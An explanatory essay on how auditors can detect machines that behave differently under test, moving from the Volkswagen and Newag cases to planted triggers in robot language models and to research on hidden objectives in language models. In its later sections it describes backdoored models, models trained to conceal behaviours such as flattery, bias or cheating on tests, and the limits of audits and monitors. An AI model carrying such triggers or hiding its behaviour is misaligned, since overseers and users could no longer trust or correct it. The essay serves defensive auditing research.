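An auditor who compares a robot's behavior in a wide laboratory corridor with its behavior in a narrow hallway can't yet conclude that it behaves differently under test, because the difference in width could also affect its behavior.

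US regulators had to decide what counts as a "defeat device" in a car. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) quotes the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) definition, which covers any device that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions for starting the engine, emergency vehicles and preventing accidents.

Scientific American explains that software that adjusts emission controls is common and can be legal, for instance when a car needs extra power on a steep hill. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. The manufacturers mostly didn't hide the software responsible and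 argued that it qualified for an exemption. Disclosing the software doesn't reduce the pollution, but it lets regulators examine the claimed exemption and reject it.

### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in real driving. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. Before the tests, they checked the cars' computers for fault codes and found none.

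Two of the cars also went through the official test at a state laboratory, where a car follows a set pattern of speeds on rollers. The researchers were measuring nitrogen oxides, which are pollutants.

| Car | Laboratory result | Emissions on the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, within the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, within the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
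| C | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on the mountain route |

The report didn't name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

The limit is about 0.043 grams per kilometre, so car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The laboratory figures come from only two runs of car A and three of car B. That would be too few to establish a small difference, but it is enough for one this large.

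Thompson and colleagues also ruled out some innocent explanations. Cold engines usually emit more nitrogen oxides, but the engines were warm on the road, so the road results should have been lower, if anything. Car A emitted up to about 90% more while its soot filter was cleaning itself, which is far too little to explain emissions at least fifteen times the limit.

Results still varied with driving conditions. Car C had trouble meeting the limit in the mountains. Car B averaged six times the limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but met it on flat stretches of motorway at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. An auditor who had tested car B only under those conditions would have found nothing wrong. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars.

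Volkswagen spent the next year blaming technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, according to the EPA's notice of violation of 18 September 2015. It recalled cars in December 2014, but regulators retested them and found little improvement. The company admitted using a defeat device only after it became clear that regulators would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. It then said that 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

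The road measurements showed a mismatch, but regulators got Volkswagen to explain it because they could stop the company from selling cars, a power that an outside auditor of a robot doesn't have.

### Tracing the code through 926 images

Contag and colleagues, most of them at universities in Bochum and San Diego, studied the software after the scandal broke. The affected cars all had a Bosch engine computer. The researchers analyzed some of its firmware by hand, using technical documents that car enthusiasts had shared. They could not be certain these were genuine, but the documents carried Bosch's copyright notice and showed no sign of alteration.

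They then wrote a program, CurveDiff, to search for the same logic in other firmware images. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 images, covering eight years and more than a dozen models. *How they did it* (jmason.ie, 2017) reports that at least one of the device's profiles was active in 333 of these. The other 73 apparently contained the logic but no settings that switched it on, so it may never have run.

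Contag and colleagues found strong signs that Bosch had written the defeat device and that Volkswagen had enabled it through settings. Exhaust measurements could not have revealed either company's role. They also found a different defeat device in the Fiat 500X, again apparently written by Bosch.

The release dates of the firmware images also make the defeat device hard to explain as an oversight. According to jmason.ie, Volkswagen Passat software released on 3 December 2014 contained a refined version of the device. Somebody was therefore still improving it more than six months after Thompson and colleagues had reported their measurements, and in the same month as the recall.

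CurveDiff searches for a device that analysts have already understood, so the 520 firmware images it did not flag could contain other devices. Firmware also can't show how much a car pollutes. The researchers automatically checked the device's effect on only one part of the engine's emission controls.

Contag and colleagues argue that software that cheats emissions tests is nearly impossible to discover by testing a car as a black box. In UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, one of them, Kirill Levchenko, says that testing on rollers "is just not enough anymore". This is a good argument against relying on the standard laboratory test, but it doesn't rule out black-box testing. Thompson and colleagues also treated the cars as black boxes, and they found the mismatch between laboratory and road emissions by driving the cars on the road.

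### The Newag trains

Impuls trains, built by the Polish company Newag, began failing in independent workshops in 2022. A workshop called SPS had one that wouldn't start, and when it coupled a working Impuls to the train to tow it away, the second train stopped as well. Railtarget reports that more than half of the trains were eventually out of service and that the Lower Silesian Railway had to change its timetable. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked them, but no such system appeared in 20,000 pages of documentation. SPS faced a penalty for every day of delay, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers.

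The group copied the software from the trains' controllers and translated it into a more readable form. *Newag admits* (Woźniak, 2024) reports that they found code that locked trains under particular conditions. Some trains locked in certain areas that contained independent workshops. Another condition was standing still for more than 21 days. One train, number 31WE-015, locked itself every year on 21 November and 21 December and recovered on the first of the following month. An independent workshop had planned to service it in November 2021. Poland's computer emergency response team judged the group's conclusions trustworthy.

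These locks are a real example of a trigger in a large machine, although the trigger was not a safety test. The trains ran normally until they met a condition that their operators didn't know about. The researchers' analysis also led to a prediction that 31WE-015 would stop on 21 November and start again on 1 December. Anyone could check this by watching the train, without relying on the researchers' reading of the code.

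Newag denies writing the locks. Its spokesman said in April 2024 that the company's source code contained no such function, and he mentioned a theory that hackers had changed the software without understanding it. Newag (2025) says in its "white book" on the affair that it can't be responsible for anomalies caused by hacking. It also accuses the researchers of endangering passengers by publicly explaining how to interfere with controllers that other manufacturers also use.

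SPS hired Dragon Sector after the trains had stopped, which doesn't fit the theory that hackers were to blame. Woźniak says Newag itself states in its lawsuit that the researchers installed no modified software. They unlocked trains by changing stored settings rather than the program, because a new version of the program would have needed certification. They did not fix 31WE-015, whose lock depended on the date.

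It is still unclear who wrote the code. Locks that stop trains in competitors' workshops would benefit a manufacturer that sells repairs, but a motive is only circumstantial evidence, and Newag has suggested that competitors tampered with its software. Comparing the software on the trains with the source code and the files Newag originally delivered could help investigators find out. If Newag had given each operator a hash of the software at delivery, the operator could have checked for later changes in minutes.

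### Newag in court

Newag sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). When the copyright case began on 28 August 2024, the company was demanding almost six million zlotys, about €1.4 million. It asked for the whole trial to be held in private, and the judge refused.

The EU's highest court had already ruled that a lawful buyer of a program may decompile it to correct errors. Newag argues that the researchers changed only a stored value, so they corrected no error and had no need to decompile anything. Woźniak replies that they could not have known which value to change without understanding the program. His reply is persuasive, but Newag's argument should worry auditors. They usually want to read a robot's software without changing it, so they would find it even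 harder than a repair workshop to show that they were correcting an error.

Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case* reported that Polish competition and law enforcement authorities had taken up the case. Separately, the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* announced that an audit of a regional government's contract for 17 Newag trains had begun in March 2024. As of late 2026, there appeared to be no published judgment or audit result establishing who wrote the locks.

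### A robot with a planted code phrase

In October 2026, researchers from Binghamton University in New York showed that a trigger can also be hidden in the model that directs a robot. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot whose language model turns a spoken request into a list of steps. When asked to cut up an apple, it would plan to find the apple, put it on the chopping board, find the knife and so on. The researchers had altered the language model so that a code phrase changed the plan, and the robot then used a fake knife to cut a model of a human hand instead of the apple.

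*Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the attack worked nearly 100% of the time on several models and that the robot's main programming looked normal in security checks. Koetsier doesn't specify the checks, so his report doesn't show that every kind of inspection would fail. The success rate is for requests that contain the trigger phrase, so an auditor who didn't know the phrase could have watched the robot cut apples for hours without seeing the attack.

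The researchers planted the trigger themselves, so the demonstration shows that such an attack is possible but isn't evidence that any robot on sale contains such a trigger. They also built a defence based on a language model, which they say could catch the attack before the robot acts. This kind of defence has an advantage here because the planning model outputs a list of steps, which a person or another program can check before the arm moves. A vision-language-action model outputs joint movements directly, so there may be no written plan to check.

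### When no line of code states the condition

Programmers wrote the conditions in the Volkswagen and Newag software as explicit instructions. Once analysts found those instructions, they could explain what triggered them and look for them in other versions. A trained policy contains no such instructions, so searching its weights for hidden behaviour requires different methods.

A robot's policy can also behave differently under test without anyone cheating, for instance because its training included few rooms as dim as the owner's bedroom. Reading Volkswagen's code could show that the difference between test and road behavior was deliberate, but an auditor with strong evidence of such a difference in a trained policy may never learn whether someone planned it.

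Measuring behaviour from the outside transfers to robots much better. Thompson and colleagues did not need to know how the engine software worked, and an auditor can compare a robot's behaviour in a laboratory and in homes without knowing how its policy works. The auditor first has to choose something to measure, such as the distance from people, the force of contact or the amount of data sent. Thompson and colleagues could compare their results with an official test and an official emissions limit in grams per kilometre, which made the mismatch much harder to dismiss.

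The method also depends on how often the bad behaviour occurs. Volkswagen's cars polluted too much in most ordinary driving, so a few days on the road were enough to expose them. Every train eventually needs maintenance, so operators were bound to run into Newag's locks, though it took years. A robot with a planted trigger phrase might behave normally in every home until someone used the phrase. The number of random trials needed to find a trigger grows in proportion to its rarity.

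### Measuring in ordinary use

The most direct response to test-dependent behaviour is to measure machines in ordinary use. ICCT (2014) combined road measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, totalling more than 140 hours and 6,400 kilometres. Most of the European data came from members of a group working on an official road test for new cars. The EU has since made such a test part of its approval process.

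Results from ordinary use are harder to interpret because nobody controls the conditions. On average, each car in the ICCT's study made only six or seven trips, so a car driven on several mountain roads could look worse than one driven only on flat roads. Homes probably vary more than roads do. Recording the conditions as well as the behaviour helps, but in a home that means filming the family, and an audit meant to protect their privacy could collect more video than the robot does.

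An official road test also has published rules, so a maker can tune its machines for it, as it did for the previous test. To avoid this, measurement has to continue after approval.

### Unannounced tests

A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests in ordinary driving conditions to look for defeat devices, and officials said they would not reveal the details in advance. A robot auditor could also keep its test plan private, and could buy robots from shops, to make it harder for a maker to prepare for a particular test.

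Secret tests, however, are difficult to check. Contag and colleagues point out that emissions tests are standardised and public so that independent parties can carry them out transparently and fairly. A maker that fails a secret test can reasonably ask whether its competitors faced the same one. The auditor can publish the test plan afterwards and use a different one next time, but this makes results from different years harder to compare.

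Outsiders can also vary a known test. *Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) sets out a method for governments and independent groups that can't read a car's code. According to the ICCT's summary, the method has seven steps and relies only on tests of the vehicle, and the researchers illustrated it with two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars. They use it to look for "suspicious" strategies. If a small change in the test causes a large jump in emissions, the maker should explain why, but it may have a valid reason.

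Even a well-kept secret doesn't help much with rare triggers, because the test plan is unlikely to include the right phrase or object.

### Comparing robots across a fleet

ICCT (2020) argues for collecting emissions data from many vehicles on US roads, partly to check for unidentified defeat devices. A large dataset can average out the effects of individual drivers and journeys, and help distinguish a fault in one machine from a feature of the design.

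In the Newag case, a director of the Mazovian railway company told a parliamentary meeting in 2024 that the company had 23 types of vehicle and had experienced the problem only with the trains at issue. This makes poor maintenance or bad luck a less likely explanation, though it doesn't show who was responsible.

Fleet comparisons work badly when the behaviour is widespread. About 90% of diesel models exceeded the emissions limit on the road, so a Volkswagen would not have stood out much from other makers' cars. Comparing robots of the same model is even less useful for finding a planted trigger, since they may all run the same policy and so behave identically. The auditor still needs an outside standard, such as the maker's laboratory results.

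### Comparing software versions

An archive of old software let CurveDiff show how long the device had existed and how it had changed, which regulators would not have seen from the latest image alone. Auditors can build a similar archive for robots by keeping a copy, or at least a hash, of every version they test.

Auditors can run the same behavioural tests on the old and new versions of a policy and compare the results. If a robot slowed down near people in both homes and laboratories before an update, but does so only in laboratories afterwards, the update is an obvious place to look for the cause. But makers may release updates faster than auditors can test them.

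The comparison also needs an earlier version that nobody has tampered with. If someone planted a trigger before the first version went on sale and later updates preserved it, the old and new robots will behave alike in every test that doesn't include the trigger.

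## What inspecting the model's weights adds

An auditor who only watches a robot may never come across a planted trigger. An inspector with a copy of the policy's weights can run the policy on a computer, search for inputs that make it misbehave, and examine or change the calculations that turn a camera image into a movement.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the general case for this kind of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that an AI system has far too many possible inputs for an auditor to understand it from its outputs alone, so the auditor has to guess which inputs matter. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

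*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. It argues that black-box tests work on any kind of model, that their results reflect how the system really behaves, and that auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly. The last advantage largely disappears with robots, because a robot may need five minutes for a chore, while a chatbot answers in seconds, and someone has to return objects to their starting positions after each test.

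### Running the policy without the robot

With the weights, an inspector can query a robot's policy about as fast as a chatbot can be queried. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) fed 10,000 moments from recordings of simulated household tasks to two published vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Each moment consisted of two camera views, the robot's own position readings and an instruction. The researchers could then change only the instruction, which is hardly possible in a real kitchen.

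Wulff and Cangelosi replaced words with synonyms or vaguer terms, swapped "left" and "right", named objects that weren't in the scene, and deleted the instruction. Both policies reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, but much less to vaguer wording or absent objects. A robot asked for something that isn't there might therefore carry on with whatever task the scene suggests. They caution that their method shows whether an instruction affects the movement, not whether the policy has interpreted it correctly.

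Testing a whole chore also requires a simulator, because each movement changes what the cameras see next. For *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran more than 420,000 task attempts, nearly all in simulation, using five vision-language-action models and one policy that takes no instructions. If each attempt took five minutes, one real robot would need four years of continuous work to complete them.

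If a single policy completed 420,000 independent simulated chores without a dangerous movement, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the rate of dangerous movements at about one in 140,000 chores. Grant and colleagues weren't running such a test, and they deliberately interfered with the policy in many of their attempts. The limit would also apply only to the simulated conditions, so tests in a simulator without toddlers would provide little evidence about safety in a home with one.

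### Searching for a dangerous input

An inspector can also work backwards from a dangerous output. Suppose a policy looks at a wine glass and requests a grip of 8 newtons. With the weights, the inspector can calculate the gradient, which shows how the requested force would change if each pixel of the image became slightly brighter or darker. The inspector then changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the force, and repeats the step:

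x ← x + η ∇F(x)

Here x is the image, F(x) is the force the policy outputs, ∇F(x) is the gradient and η sets the size of each step. After enough steps, the policy may output 40 newtons for an image that still looks like a wine glass to us.

According to Casper and colleagues, searches of this kind find weaknesses in vision systems much more effectively than unguided trial and error. The search may produce an image that no real camera would capture, so the inspector might limit it to changes that could occur in a home, such as different lighting or a pattern printed on the glass. Instructions are harder to search because a word can't change by a small amount, although researchers have found ways to approximate such changes.

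The search may also fail to find a planted code phrase. The gradient can guide the search only if getting closer to the phrase changes the output, and half the phrase may have no effect.

Auditors can also train a copy of the model a little further and see what emerges. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that adjusting a limited number of parameters, using a small, fixed set of examples, can bring out a hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know its trigger. This would help an auditor looking for a code phrase. But the experiments involved only language models in controlled settings, and the paper acknowledges that the method still needs comparing with other auditing tools.

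### Reading the activity inside

A neural network turns a camera image into a movement by calculating many intermediate numbers, called activations. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that an end-to-end vision-language-action model may not expose its estimate of the scene, its reasoning or its plan. If it doesn't, anyone who wants to examine them has to look in the activations.

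The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a fact from the activations. Take the hypothetical blue robot that slows down near people who are upright but not near people on the floor. An inspector could show its policy pictures of rooms with and without someone lying down, and train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the policy has registered the person and ignores them anyway. If it fails, the policy may not have registered the person. (The probe might also have been too simple to find the information.)

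Finding information in a policy doesn't show that the policy uses it. In all five vision-language-action models, Grant and colleagues could use a probe to identify the type of instruction from late activations with more than 99% accuracy, although the instruction often had little effect on the robot's behaviour. When they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. An outsider could have discovered that by giving the robot the same instruction. The probe added evidence that the instruction had reached the network's later layers, so the policy didn't fail because it never received the instruction.

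An inspector has to choose in advance what a probe should look for. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a list of candidate features, which the inspector then tries to interpret. It rewrites the activations x at one point in the network as a sum of directions taken from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Each u is the direction for one feature, each α measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. During training, the autoencoder minimises the error in this sum plus a penalty proportional to the total of the α values. The penalty pushes most α values to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as "the gripper is near the bowl".

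In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used this method to investigate failures. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, someone watching can't tell whether the policy got the bowl's position wrong or the timing of the grip. If the feature for "about to close" is active while the feature for "near the bowl" is not, the error was in the timing.

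To avoid naming features after what they hoped to find, Ahmed and colleagues chose names from a fixed list by a set rule. They counted a name as valid only if it was correct at least 90% of the time the feature was active in new recordings. An earlier study by Swann and colleagues found that most features respond only to a narrow set of scenes. At most one in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200. Narrow features would make poor alarms, since one that detects people in only one kitchen could miss them elsewhere. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the earlier result to how the study averaged activations, and their own names held up on a held-out task.

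The system was much better at detecting failures than at explaining them. In simulated tasks with π0.5, it caught 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 3% of successes, while a monitor that used all the activations caught 95% and wrongly flagged 6%. But its written diagnoses were right about the failure type in only 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA. On a real arm, the main monitor did not clearly do better than chance, partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds. A variant caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove, with one false alarm.

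*Progress Probes P²* (2026) also uses probes, in this case to track how far a task has progressed and raise an alarm when progress departs from normal. Detecting a failure may not require the weights, though. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a detector that uses only the actions a policy outputs. It argues that detectors based on internal activity struggle with new tasks because the activations mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour. An auditor whose log includes the policy's outputs could try the same approach.

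### Changing the activity to test a cause

An inspector can test whether a policy uses a feature by changing the feature and seeing whether the movement changes. Häon and Stocking's team did this with individual neurons in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They chose neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow" and set them to fixed values while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. The arm moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones, although the effect ranged from negligible to large. They also tested the method with another policy on a real arm.

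Ahmed and colleagues made similar changes to the features they had named. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement in OpenVLA, holding one feature at a high value made the arm perform the named movement on at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% before. In π0.5, a feature named for movement in one direction had the opposite effect, cutting the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The name correctly described when the feature was active, but an inspector relying on it would have predicted the wrong movement.

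Another test, called activation patching, can locate where an instruction affects a movement. Wulff and Cangelosi ran a policy once with the original instruction and once with an altered one, such as "right plate" instead of "left plate". They then repeated the altered run, but replaced the activations at one layer with those from the original run. For layer ℓ, the effect is:

effect(ℓ) = M(altered run with layer ℓ restored) − M(altered run)

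M measures how far the policy's output is from the correct movement. If restoring a layer greatly reduces M, that layer carries information about the instruction that affects the movement. The test requires a separate run for every layer, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the result. The estimates were reliable for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, which is a good reason to check the estimates on each new policy.

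Grant and colleagues replaced much more of the activity. They recorded a policy's activations during one task, then inserted them while the policy had a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 attempts. The figure was 52.1% for a smaller model, SmolVLA, and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. GR00T's figure fell to 6.7% when the researchers compared the speed of the robot's hand instead of the policy's commands, so its result depends heavily on the measure.

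When the experiment was repeated on a real UR10e arm, substituting activity recorded during block-stacking made the arm stack blocks in all 26 attempts, although its instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. The reverse substitution worked in 18 of 26 attempts. The arm never did the wrong task without the recorded activity, and did so only once in 48 attempts with random activity of the same strength.

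The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. With the recorded activations, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 attempts, sometimes closing its hand on nothing. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements as fixed positions in space, which would explain why such policies often fail when someone moves an object slightly. The experiment supports this for the late layers whose activations they replaced. But without the recorded activations, the arm reached for the object at its new position, so earlier parts of the policy must have accounted for the move.

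Switching off a single feature is a less reliable test. It had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task that Grant and colleagues tried, apparently because policies spread the same information over several features. A feature may therefore be part of a trigger even if the robot behaves the same when an inspector switches it off.

### Can inspectors find what somebody has hidden?

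None of these robot experiments tested whether an inspector could find a deliberately hidden behaviour. The evidence on that question comes from language models.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three teams found it, and the fourth, which had neither the weights nor the training data, did not. This fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but one unsuccessful team is weak evidence, and we can't tell from the exercise whether that team would have benefited more from the weights or from the data.

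AuditBench is a larger test, and its results are less encouraging for weight-level inspection. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model, with a different set of tools each time, and submitted ten guesses.

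The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised that to 58% by having the model continue raw text, without the usual chat format, from many different openings that a second AI system wrote. This tool didn't look inside the model. On the models easiest to audit, tools that examined or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

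Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, though they helped in individual cases. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised the investigator's success from 1 of 16 attempts to 8, but two of the black-box tools reached 15. The investigator also used some tools badly. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might do better with the same evidence.

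These results are a weaker argument against inspecting a robot's weights than they seem, because the best black-box tools in AuditBench require control over the exact text a model receives or the first words of its answer. An inspector with the weights of the robot's language model has that control, but someone who can only talk to the robot doesn't.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) investigated when tools that inspect a model's internals help. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation and some gave none. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

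Asking the model for explanations worked at least as well as any internal tool when the explanations were true. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. A policy that outputs only movements resembles this second case because it produces no explanations. The improvement is small given that the hidden rules were simple and the auditor had full access.

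Planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers usually create them with narrow extra training, and that results can vary with the training method. It also notes that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours would find those a model acquired on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect their planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training leaves clear traces in a model.

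Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under common cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant backdoors in certain kinds of model that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights. An inspector who finds no trigger in a robot's policy can therefore report which searches found nothing, but can't certify that the policy has no backdoor.

### Getting the right weights

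The robot policies in these studies have published weights, but a company selling a humanoid may keep its model's weights secret. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could let auditors run tests through a special interface, or at a secure site, without letting them copy the model. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency sending inspectors to nuclear facilities.

If a company has built its policy on a published model, an inspector can learn something from the public version. Häon and colleagues compared a published policy before and after further training for a particular robot arm. The training mostly changed how the network's neurons related to movement commands, and only modestly affected those related to ordinary words. But a company could introduce a fault or a trigger during this further training, so finding none in the public version doesn't rule them out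 in the robot.

Someone also has to show that the inspected weights are the ones the robot uses. If the policy is stored on the robot, the inspector can compare hashes, and attestation can help if it covers the weights file. If the policy is on the maker's server, the owner has no file to check, and the maker could replace the model after the inspection.

Even the right weights describe only part of the robot. The schemes in Gong et al. and Feng et al. both put telemetry and cloud services outside the decision-making model. Someone who understood every calculation in a G1's policy would still not know that the robot sends status messages to its maker, or whether an employee can take over its arms.

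### Four kinds of evidence compared

The table compares what each kind of evidence can establish on its own, assuming it is authentic and the instruments worked. "Proves" means the evidence can settle the claim. "Bounds" means it can set a limit on how much or how often something happened. "Suggests" means it can make the claim more or less likely but leaves other explanations open. "Silent" means it has no direct bearing on the claim.

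| Claim | Network traffic | Firmware, without the weights | Actuator logs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot sent data to a particular server | Proves | Suggests | Silent | Silent |
| It sent no continuous video during the recording | Bounds | Suggests | Silent | Silent |
| Its software includes a remote-control function | Suggests | Proves | Suggests | Silent |
| A person was steering it at a given moment | Suggests | Silent | Suggests | Silent |
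| The gripper applied 40 newtons | Silent | Silent | Proves | Silent |
| The policy rarely requests too much force | Silent | Silent | Bounds | Bounds |
| The policy requested 40 newtons because it mistook the glass for a steel cup | Silent | Silent | Suggests | Suggests |
| The policy contains no planted trigger | Silent | Silent | Suggests | Suggests |

Inspecting the weights gives only an upper limit on how often the policy requests too much force, even though they contain everything the policy has learned. The inspector can calculate the policy's response to any particular image, but there are too many possible images to try them all. The inspector instead runs a large sample and calculates the limit from the results, as an auditor does with a real robot.

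An inspector also can't tell from the weights alone whether a person was steering, but the weights can help if the robot saved its camera images, position readings and instruction. The inspector can give the policy the same inputs and compare its output with the logged commands. If the policy would have moved the arm left but the log shows a command to move right, something else was probably in control, perhaps a person or a safety program. The comparison is harder for policies such as π0.5, which start each calculation from random numbers and so can produce somewhat different movements from the same inputs. Unless the robot saved those numbers too, the inspector has to run the policy many times and check whether the logged command falls outside the usual range.
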